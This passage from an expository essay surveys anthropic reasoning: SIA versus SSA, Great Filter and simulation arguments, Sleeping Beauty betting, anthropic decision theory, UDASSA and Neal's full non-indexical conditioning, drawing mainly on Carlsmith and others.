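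SSA's answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people at our stage, everyone in it shares our situation in both cases, and our chance stays at 5%. If it also includes the inhabitants of the civilization that spreads, and they outnumber one civilization at our stage by a million to one, our chance falls to about 0.02% again. This time SIA does not cancel SSA's pessimism, as *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* points out, because more people at our stage means better odds under both rules. Grace's thesis likewise found that SSA's result varied with some of the parameters, whereas SIA reliably raised the estimated risk of extinction.

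In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Mark Xu supposes that one star in ten billion produces a civilization that spreads. The share of stars that produce a civilization at our stage could be anything from one in ten billion to all of them, with each power of ten equally likely. SIA then raises the probability that this share exceeds one in ten from 10% to 90%. Xu notes that the true share must be lower than one in ten, since we would have noticed neighbors if civilizations were that common, but SIA still favors the highest share consistent with our not having seen any.

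A filter ahead of us could limit how fast civilizations expand without killing anyone. Xu quotes an example from Jay Olson and Toby Ord (2021), in which you hear two equally convincing lectures. One leads you to think that civilizations can expand at only a tenth of the speed of light, and the other that they can reach nine tenths. Slow expansion would leave room for about 1,000 times as many civilizations at our stage today, so under SIA you would be 99.9% confident that expansion is slow.

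An early reply, *SIA won't doom you*, objects that Grace's argument ignores time. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, so a civilization that reaches our stage billions of years from now isn't in our situation. In the small example, the ratio is still 1,000 to 1 if the same share of civilizations arrives at the right time in both cases. But timing also affects what we can infer from an empty sky, since distant civilizations may already be expanding without their light having reached us.

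Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* considers "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they occupy. In this model, SIA leads to high confidence that there are many of them, but that we would typically have to wait another 1.5 billion years to see one. SSA, with observers in intelligent civilizations as the reference class, gives more weight to our being alone. If many civilizations can spread without our seeing them, an empty sky is weaker evidence that nearly all civilizations fail.

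### Simulated people

The largest populations of people in our situation might be simulated. Xu, who wrote the piece from interviews with Carl Shulman and does not endorse SIA, argues that a civilization that spreads across space could run enormous numbers of computer simulations of people like us. Suppose it simulated a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as would live there naturally if every civilization failed to spread. SIA would then favor this scenario over the late filter by a trillion to one. You would conclude that you are probably in a simulation, and you would learn little about where the filter lies outside it. In the discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, its author also reports that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations.

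This is less reassuring than it sounds, because SIA lowers the chance that humanity will spread among the stars we see whether or not we are simulated. If we assume we are not simulated, the simulated people no longer count, and SIA again favors a late filter. If we are simulated, Carlsmith points out, our descendants are much less likely to fill the space around us, because simulating a future that large would take so much computing power.

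Carlsmith is unwilling to conclude much from these arguments in practice. He is most willing to accept that SIA undermines the traditional Doomsday Argument. He doubts that the reasoning should stop at simulations of people at our stage, because other hypotheses contain even more people in exactly your situation. For example, an advanced civilization might be obsessed with simulating this one moment of your life over and over. SIA also seems to imply certainty that the universe is infinite, which makes it even harder to compare the numbers of people. Carlsmith recommends caution, but he does not want to ignore anthropic evidence, since it might be the only evidence we have on questions like the Great Filter.

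### Accepting the philosopher's conclusion

In the original essays, Carlsmith suggests that the Presumptuous Philosopher may be a "good bullet", meaning an unwelcome conclusion worth accepting because the ways of avoiding it are worse. He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent lives. This claim follows from adding up everyone's welfare. To avoid it, some philosophers have gone as far as denying that "better than" always puts outcomes in a consistent order. Carlsmith also sees a similarity in structure, since in both cases a huge number of people can outweigh everything else, even though each person contributes only a little welfare in the repugnant conclusion and has only a low prior probability of existing in the Presumptuous Philosopher.

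Carlsmith says only that we shouldn't reject an otherwise attractive theory because of one case, not that we should accept either conclusion. The comparison is limited because population ethicists have proofs that avoiding the repugnant conclusion commits you to something else unpleasant, and nobody has yet given an equivalent proof in anthropics. The physicists' experiment could also prove the philosopher wrong, whereas the repugnant conclusion can't be tested by experiment.

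In a comment on Carlsmith's last essay, Jesse Clifton proposes instead accepting SSA with the minimal reference class, along with the counterintuitive result that you stay at 1/2 after seeing your red jacket. Clifton compares your existence to drawing a ball from an urn that contains either 10 balls or 100, with equal probability. You wouldn't conclude from drawing a ball that the urn probably held 100.

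Adelstein offers the opposite analogy. There are a googolplex of eggs, a number far too large to write out, and either every egg hatches into a person or only a few million do. If you hatch, you should be nearly certain that they all did. This seems especially clear if everyone had a few seconds to think about the odds while still in the egg, and Adelstein argues that those few seconds can't change the conclusion.

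The two analogies differ in whether you might have failed to exist. In the urn analogy, you were always going to draw some ball, whereas in the egg analogy, your egg might never have hatched. A defender of SSA can therefore accept the reasoning of someone who was thinking inside the egg and reject it for everyone else, because only the person in the egg knows that there was a candidate who might not have hatched. Adelstein's analogy makes the philosopher's reasoning look natural, but it relies on a picture of possible people waiting to exist, which SSA's supporters reject.

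Other critics refuse to choose between the rules. A commenter on *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* complains of "anthropical whataboutism", meaning people defending SIA's absurd results by pointing to SSA's. This is a good objection to anyone who infers from that comparison that SIA is true, but not to Carlsmith's claim that SIA is better than SSA.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Ape in the coat suggests changing your probabilities only when SIA and SSA agree that you should. This gives the right answer for the ten people in jackets and avoids both the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion and the conclusion that the boulder will swerve. But it keeps one of SSA's problems, because Beauty would still answer 1/3 in Dorr's version with the bell and 1/2 in the original.

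### From two awakenings to a zillion

Häggström suspects that no third option avoids every presumptuous result, and Carlsmith has an argument for the same suspicion. Suppose you answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, perhaps because the version with the bell persuaded you. If tails produced a trillion awakenings instead of two, the same reasoning would give heads a probability of one in a trillion and one. Carlsmith sees no reason why the reasoning would stop working for large numbers, and the Presumptuous Philosopher is the same case with theories of physics in place of the sides of the coin. If so, an improved theory that kept the answer 1/3 would also keep the philosopher's conclusion, unless it gave each additional awakening less weight than the one before.

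Answering 1/2 also leads to extreme confidence if you get there by SSA with all the awakenings in the reference class. If the coin is tossed on Monday night and tails means a trillion awakenings instead of two, learning that it is Monday raises Beauty's odds of heads to a trillion to one, rather than two to one. In Adelstein's version, Beauty will wake infinitely many times unless a poker game on the first evening produces ten royal flushes in a row. This use of SSA implies that she should be certain of the royal flushes once she learns that it is the first day.

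*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* challenges Carlsmith's argument most directly, by treating chance events differently from theories. It argues that when a coin toss decides how many observers there are, you should favor the outcome with more of them, which gives the answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty. But you should not favor a theory of everything because it implies more observers, since only one of the competing theories could ever have been true. This would let someone give the thirder's answer in Sleeping Beauty, however many awakenings there are, and still side with the physicists against the presumptuous philosopher.

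Carlsmith mentions a similar difference, that the prior comes from an objective frequency in one case and from accumulated evidence in the other, but doesn't see why it should matter. The distinction does have an awkward consequence. Suppose physicists discovered that a random event just after the Big Bang had settled whether the universe would follow T1 or T2. The choice between them would then be a matter of chance, and the philosopher's trillion to one would become correct, although neither theory would contain any more people than before. The paper's answer is that a true theory of everything would have to cover both outcomes, so T1 and T2 would never have been rival theories of everything. To use the distinction, you would therefore need to know which features of the universe are laws and which are accidents before deciding whether to count observers.

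## Infinite worlds, bets and the Universal Distribution

Carlsmith finds SIA harder to accept when it is applied to infinite numbers of people than in the earlier objections, which involved large but finite numbers. If a world with infinitely many observers who share your evidence has any prior probability, however small, SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite and that infinitely many people are in your situation. But physicists still take finite universes seriously, and people in a finite universe could reason exactly as you do and become certain of something false.

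SIA can't be used to work out which infinite world you are in. Suppose God has a button that creates infinitely many copies of you. He presses it once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Two infinite batches contain no more people than one, so calculating the probability of heads means dividing infinity by infinity. You could answer 1/2 because the totals match, or 1/3 because tails involves twice as many presses, but SIA supports neither. You could instead compare how densely your copies fill a growing region of space, but you would have to choose how the region grows, and in some worlds the density never converges.

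The formula can fail even if every possible world is finite. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that SIA breaks down whenever the *expected* number of observers is infinite. For example, there might be a 1/2 chance of two people in your situation, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. SIA gives all these worlds the same weight, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to one. A related problem arises if someone tells you that an unimaginably large number of your copies are hidden in your closet. SIA makes you believe this claim unless your prior for it shrinks as fast as the number of copies grows.

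Carlsmith defends SIA by arguing that respectable theories have the same trouble. Under expected utility theory, a tiny chance of a vast reward can dominate a decision, and the view that we should add up everyone's welfare doesn't determine whether saving one more life improves an infinite world. People haven't abandoned either theory because of this. But SIA differs from a theory of value that gives infinite worlds overwhelming weight, because it also makes you certain that you live in one, which is a claim about physics.

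SSA can lead to the opposite certainty. Any finite population, such as the first 200 billion humans, makes up a zero fraction of an infinite reference class. So once you know that you belong to such a population, you become certain that the class is finite.

Both rules also assume that observers come in whole numbers. Suppose a computer with wires two atoms thick is running a mind, and someone slowly separates it into two computers with wires one atom thick, each running the same mind. There is one observer at the start and two at the end, but no obvious moment when the second appears. Carlsmith accepts that this is a problem, but doubts that any theory can avoid counting observers altogether, because we need to count them in ordinary cases like God's white rooms.

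### Betting on Beauty's coin

Some philosophers try to settle Sleeping Beauty by asking which answer leads to good bets. Suppose at every waking, Beauty can accept a bet that pays her $10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $10 if it landed tails. A halfer considers this fair. But she wins $10 once on heads and loses $10 twice on tails, so accepting every time loses her $5 on average. A thirder demands $20 for heads against a $10 loss for tails, and at those odds she breaks even on average.

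This argument for 1/3 assumes that Beauty ignores what she does at her other waking. Suppose she follows evidential decision theory, treats her choice as evidence of what she chooses at the other waking, and cares about the money she wins or loses there. As a halfer, she sees a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 50% chance of losing $20 in total, so she refuses the bet and demands $20, as the thirder did.

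A thirder who reasons in this way sees a 1/3 chance of heads and a 2/3 chance of losing $20, so she demands $40 against $10, the odds that would be fair if heads had a probability of 1/5. This conflicts with what she wanted on Sunday, when a bet of $30 against $10 would have looked good because half of $30 minus half of $20 is an expected gain of $5. When she wakes, she refuses that bet because a third of $30 is less than two thirds of $20. SSA has the same problem in Dorr's version with the bell, where it also gives heads a probability of 1/3 once no bell has rung, and the same reasoning then leads to bets at 1/5.

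Carlsmith concludes that betting depends on too many other things to settle what you should believe. The halfer who demands $20 can still expect to find the coin heads up half the time when she leaves the room. If you want to act on the plan you would have chosen in advance, you can adopt an "updateless" decision theory without changing your beliefs. Carlsmith also thinks that people who ask whether the universe contains many copies of them usually want to know what is true rather than which bets to take.

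### Decisions without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong takes the opposite view, that probability is the wrong tool here. Over many repetitions, the coin lands heads in half of the experiments, but only a third of the awakenings follow heads, and the concept of long-run frequency doesn't settle whether to count experiments or awakenings. His anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probability of the coin toss, Beauty's values, and the fact that she will make the same choice at every awakening. She picks the policy she would have committed to on Sunday.

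Armstrong asks what Beauty should pay, at each waking, for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total across her awakenings, her expected gain from paying £x each time is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x. This is positive below £2/3, so she bets like a thirder. If she cares about the average per awakening, her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, so she pays up to £1/2, like a halfer. If she also averages over other people, the most she will pay rises from £1/2 toward £2/3 as their number grows. SSA's answer in Sleeping Beauty shifts in the same way as the reference class grows, so the puzzle about which reference class to use becomes a question about whose welfare she is averaging.

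In the Presumptuous Philosopher, someone who wants to maximize total welfare accepts enormous odds on the larger universe because so many philosophers there will win the same bet. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds. Armstrong explains the Doomsday Argument in a similar way. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, which would make its total population a thousand times larger. You can choose between a bet that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. If you care about average welfare, the coin bet is worth about 500 times as much to you, because it might pay out when the population is small and £1 raises the average more. You would therefore choose as if you expected extinction, even though you put its probability at 50%.

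The theory can also handle infinitely many observers if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's question about how the coin landed. He also asks how you could choose the right policy without starting from some probabilities, and whether those probabilities might already depend on anthropic questions.

Anthony DiGiovanni defends keeping anthropic beliefs in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). His main target is the philosopher Ray Briggs's argument that a thirder who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) loses money however the coin lands. On Sunday, Beauty can bet $15 on heads at even odds. At each waking, she can take a bet that costs her $20 on heads and pays her $5 on tails. Briggs adds a few cents to make the bets attractive. When she wakes, she sees a 1/3 chance of losing $20 and a 2/3 chance of winning $10 across her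 two awakenings. These balance, so the extra cents make the bet worth taking. If she takes every bet, she loses about $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can make binding commitments on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the later bet. If she can't, the Sunday bet is already in the past when she wakes, and the remaining bet is favorable given what she believes. Changing her beliefs to avoid the loss would make her estimate of how the coin landed depend on her decision theory and on how much she cares about her other awakening, which DiGiovanni finds bizarre. DiGiovanni accepts that Beauty may therefore do something on Monday that she would have paid on Sunday to prevent, and admits to having no argument against someone who insists on acting as they would have chosen on Sunday.

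*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) avoids the conflict by changing Beauty's goal. If she maximizes the growth rate of her wealth rather than her expected winnings, she chooses the same bets on Sunday as when she wakes, and no set of bets can guarantee her a loss. At even odds, for example, she would stake a third of her wealth on tails each time she wakes.

### Weighting people by simplicity

In a companion essay, Carlsmith considers UDASSA, which some readers of the original series recommended. It combines the Universal Distribution (UD), which favors observations that short computer programs can produce, with the "Absolute Self-Selection Assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai proposed the idea on a mailing list, and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

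Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines the UD using a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A string's probability is the chance that the machine outputs it when given a random program. In Carlsmith's version, programs use three equally likely symbols: 0, 1 and a marker that ends the program. Each extra symbol divides a program's probability by three, so the shortest programs matter most. In Solomonoff induction, you encode your experiences as a string, discard every program that doesn't produce it, and use the rest to predict what you will see next.

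To apply the Universal Distribution to anthropics, supporters usually assume that the shortest programs for your experiences have two parts. One part simulates a world, and the other, which Carlsmith calls the "claw", finds an observer in that world and outputs their experiences. In a given world, you are then more likely to be someone a short claw can find. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the programs do both jobs, since writing down the laws of physics and a location seems easier than writing down every observation. It is less clear that the two parts would be separate, because a program might save space by using the same symbols for both.

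Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005) treats the Universal Distribution (UD) as a theory of what exists and the self-selection assumption as roughly a theory of what we can know. Carlsmith sets this view aside because you can use the UD as a prior and still believe in an ordinary physical world.

Suppose the claw finds people by their room numbers, written in binary. Room 1 gets a weight of 1/3, rooms 2 and 3 get 1/9 each, and rooms 4 to 7 get 1/27 each. Each group has twice as many rooms as the last, but each room gets a third as much weight, so the weights of infinitely many rooms add up to exactly 1. The first million rooms have more than 99.9% of the weight. If God creates a million people on heads and infinitely many on tails, tails becomes only very slightly more likely than heads. In the extreme coin toss, with one person on heads or a million on tails, the odds of heads to tails are about 1:3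 rather than 1:1,000,000. A believer in UDASSA would therefore be much less confident than the presumptuous philosopher.

Supporters also hope that UDASSA can explain why you are probably not a freak brain produced by chance, even if such brains greatly outnumber ordinary people. Carlsmith compares this to finding a copy of *Hamlet*. If one copy stands on a pedestal and another is somewhere in a library of all possible books, "the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter description than one that picks out the library copy. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) credits Marcus Hutter and Markus Müller with showing that, under a prior of this kind, observers will regard themselves as ordinary even if they know their universe is full of freak brains.

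Christiano also argued that UDASSA solves the problem of the dividing computer. A program can find the mind in either layer of the thick computer before the split, or in either thin computer after it. The total weight stays the same, so you don't have to decide when one observer became two. But a simulated person on a thick computer would have twice the weight of one on a thin computer. Dai asked whether such a person should be indifferent between moving to a thinner computer and taking a 50% risk of being shut down.

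### The importance of your room number

UDASSA's way of handling infinities also has strange consequences in small, finite cases. Ten in binary is 1010, three digits longer than 1, so you are 27 times more likely to be in room 1 than in room 10. Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism", as if low room numbers attracted souls.

Suppose God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and you care only about the waking you are now in. The Universal Distribution favors room 1 because its number is shorter in binary, and here it gives room 1 a probability of 75%. You would then accept a bet that pays $30 if you are in room 1 and costs $70 if you are in room 2, because 75% of $30 minus 25% of $70 is $5. But you would accept it in both rooms, and the two bets together always lose $40. Carlsmith would not expect to walk out of room 1 three times out of four. If the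 rooms were numbered 0 and 1, both numbers would have one binary digit, so you would give each room 50% and refuse the bet.

Some supporters take the weights to measure how much they care about each person, rather than how likely they are to be that person. Carlsmith answers that caring 27 times as much about someone because of a room number would be prejudice.

Real claws probably wouldn't use room numbers, so a defender of UDASSA could hope that the true differences in weight between people are smaller. But the more equally UDASSA weights people, the more its answers resemble SIA's, including the presumptuous philosopher's confidence.

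*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) partly avoids this by using a related measure to assign a probability to what you will see next, based on how well your past experience helps to compress it. Two futures of equal length with no special connection to your past get about the same probability, which approximately restores the principle of indifference in some cases. The result still depends on which universal machine you choose.

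### Which program is shortest?

Carlsmith's other main objection is that nobody knows what UDASSA implies. In "God's weird coin toss", God creates ten identical people in ten rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and 90 people in 90 rooms if it lands tails. The first ten prime numbers label the heads rooms from left to right. The people wear progressively larger hats from right to left, and a pigeon singing a Britney Spears song sits on every second hat. The tails rooms are similar. The probability of heads is 1/10 on SIA, and 1/2 on SSA with the people God creates as the reference class.

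To apply UDASSA, you would need to know whether the shortest claw finds people by primes, hats, pigeons or something else. No general method can identify the shortest program, because some programs run forever and you can't always tell which. If the shortest claw picked someone at random from a reference class, UDASSA would give the same answers as SSA. You could reasonably treat the ten people on heads as equally likely because you have no idea which of them is easiest to find, but you still wouldn't know how to compare them with the 90 people on tails.

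People who have tried to apply the method disagree about what it implies, which supports this objection. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* imagines a coin toss that decides whether somebody copies you. It argues that you should assign a 50% chance to being uncopied and 25% to being each of the two copies, because you need an extra bit to say which copy you are. If somebody then shoots one copy, the survivor no longer needs that bit, so the odds return to even. The post uses this shift to build a series of bets that leaves every copy worse off and the uncopied person no better off. A commenter replies that surviving is evidence of not having been copied, so the odds should be 2:1 in favor of being uncopied, and at those odds you would refuse the last bet. Another commenter argues that Solomonoff induction gives the thirder's answer in the first place.

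King and Ravid, in *UDASSA*, give a more abstract reason to favor the approach. They note that the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any other rule for sampling observers has a limit that depends only on the other rule's complexity. Carlsmith considers a similar argument, that UDASSA lets you learn from experience which anthropic theory works, but answers that you can divide your confidence among several theories without UDASSA.

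Finney (2005), *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, also acknowledges a problem with the prior itself, which is implicit in one of Dai's thought experiments. The UD gives zero probability to a device that could always determine whether a program will halt, because no Turing machine can do this. Anyone who isn't certain that such a device is impossible therefore has reason to hesitate before adopting the UD.

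Dai eventually abandoned UDASSA for updateless decision theory. In a comment to Christiano, he pointed out that UDASSA gives weights to momentary experiences but doesn't connect them into lives. If someone copies you and then copies the copy, UDASSA doesn't settle whether your chance of ending up as the original is 1/2 or 1/3. Christiano wrote in 2011 that UDASSA was the only framework he would be comfortable using for a real decision. Carlsmith advises against making important decisions that depend on it, but thinks it deserves more work, especially on infinite worlds.

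### Using everything you remember

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) proposes replacing both SIA and SSA with ordinary updating on all your memories. You update on the fact that *someone* has exactly those memories, and ignore the fact that it is you. Each observer has only a tiny chance of having them, so doubling the number of observers roughly doubles the chance that someone does. This usually gives SIA's answers without needing a reference class. In a large enough universe, however, someone almost certainly has your memories anyway, so adding more observers makes no difference. Neal therefore limits most of the argument to universes small enough that exact duplicates are unlikely.

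Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, object that Neal's method still produces a presumptuous philosopher. Their prior for the chance of life arising on a suitable planet is spread evenly over many powers of ten. Someone who used Neal's method and knew only their own memories would become 99.9% sure that this chance exceeds one in a thousand. They remove the effect by also including the probability of being selected from all the observers. Your existence then shows only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer. But this change brings back the Doomsday Argument, which they accept in a mild form, and they acknowledge that anyone who adopts their method also accepts SSA.
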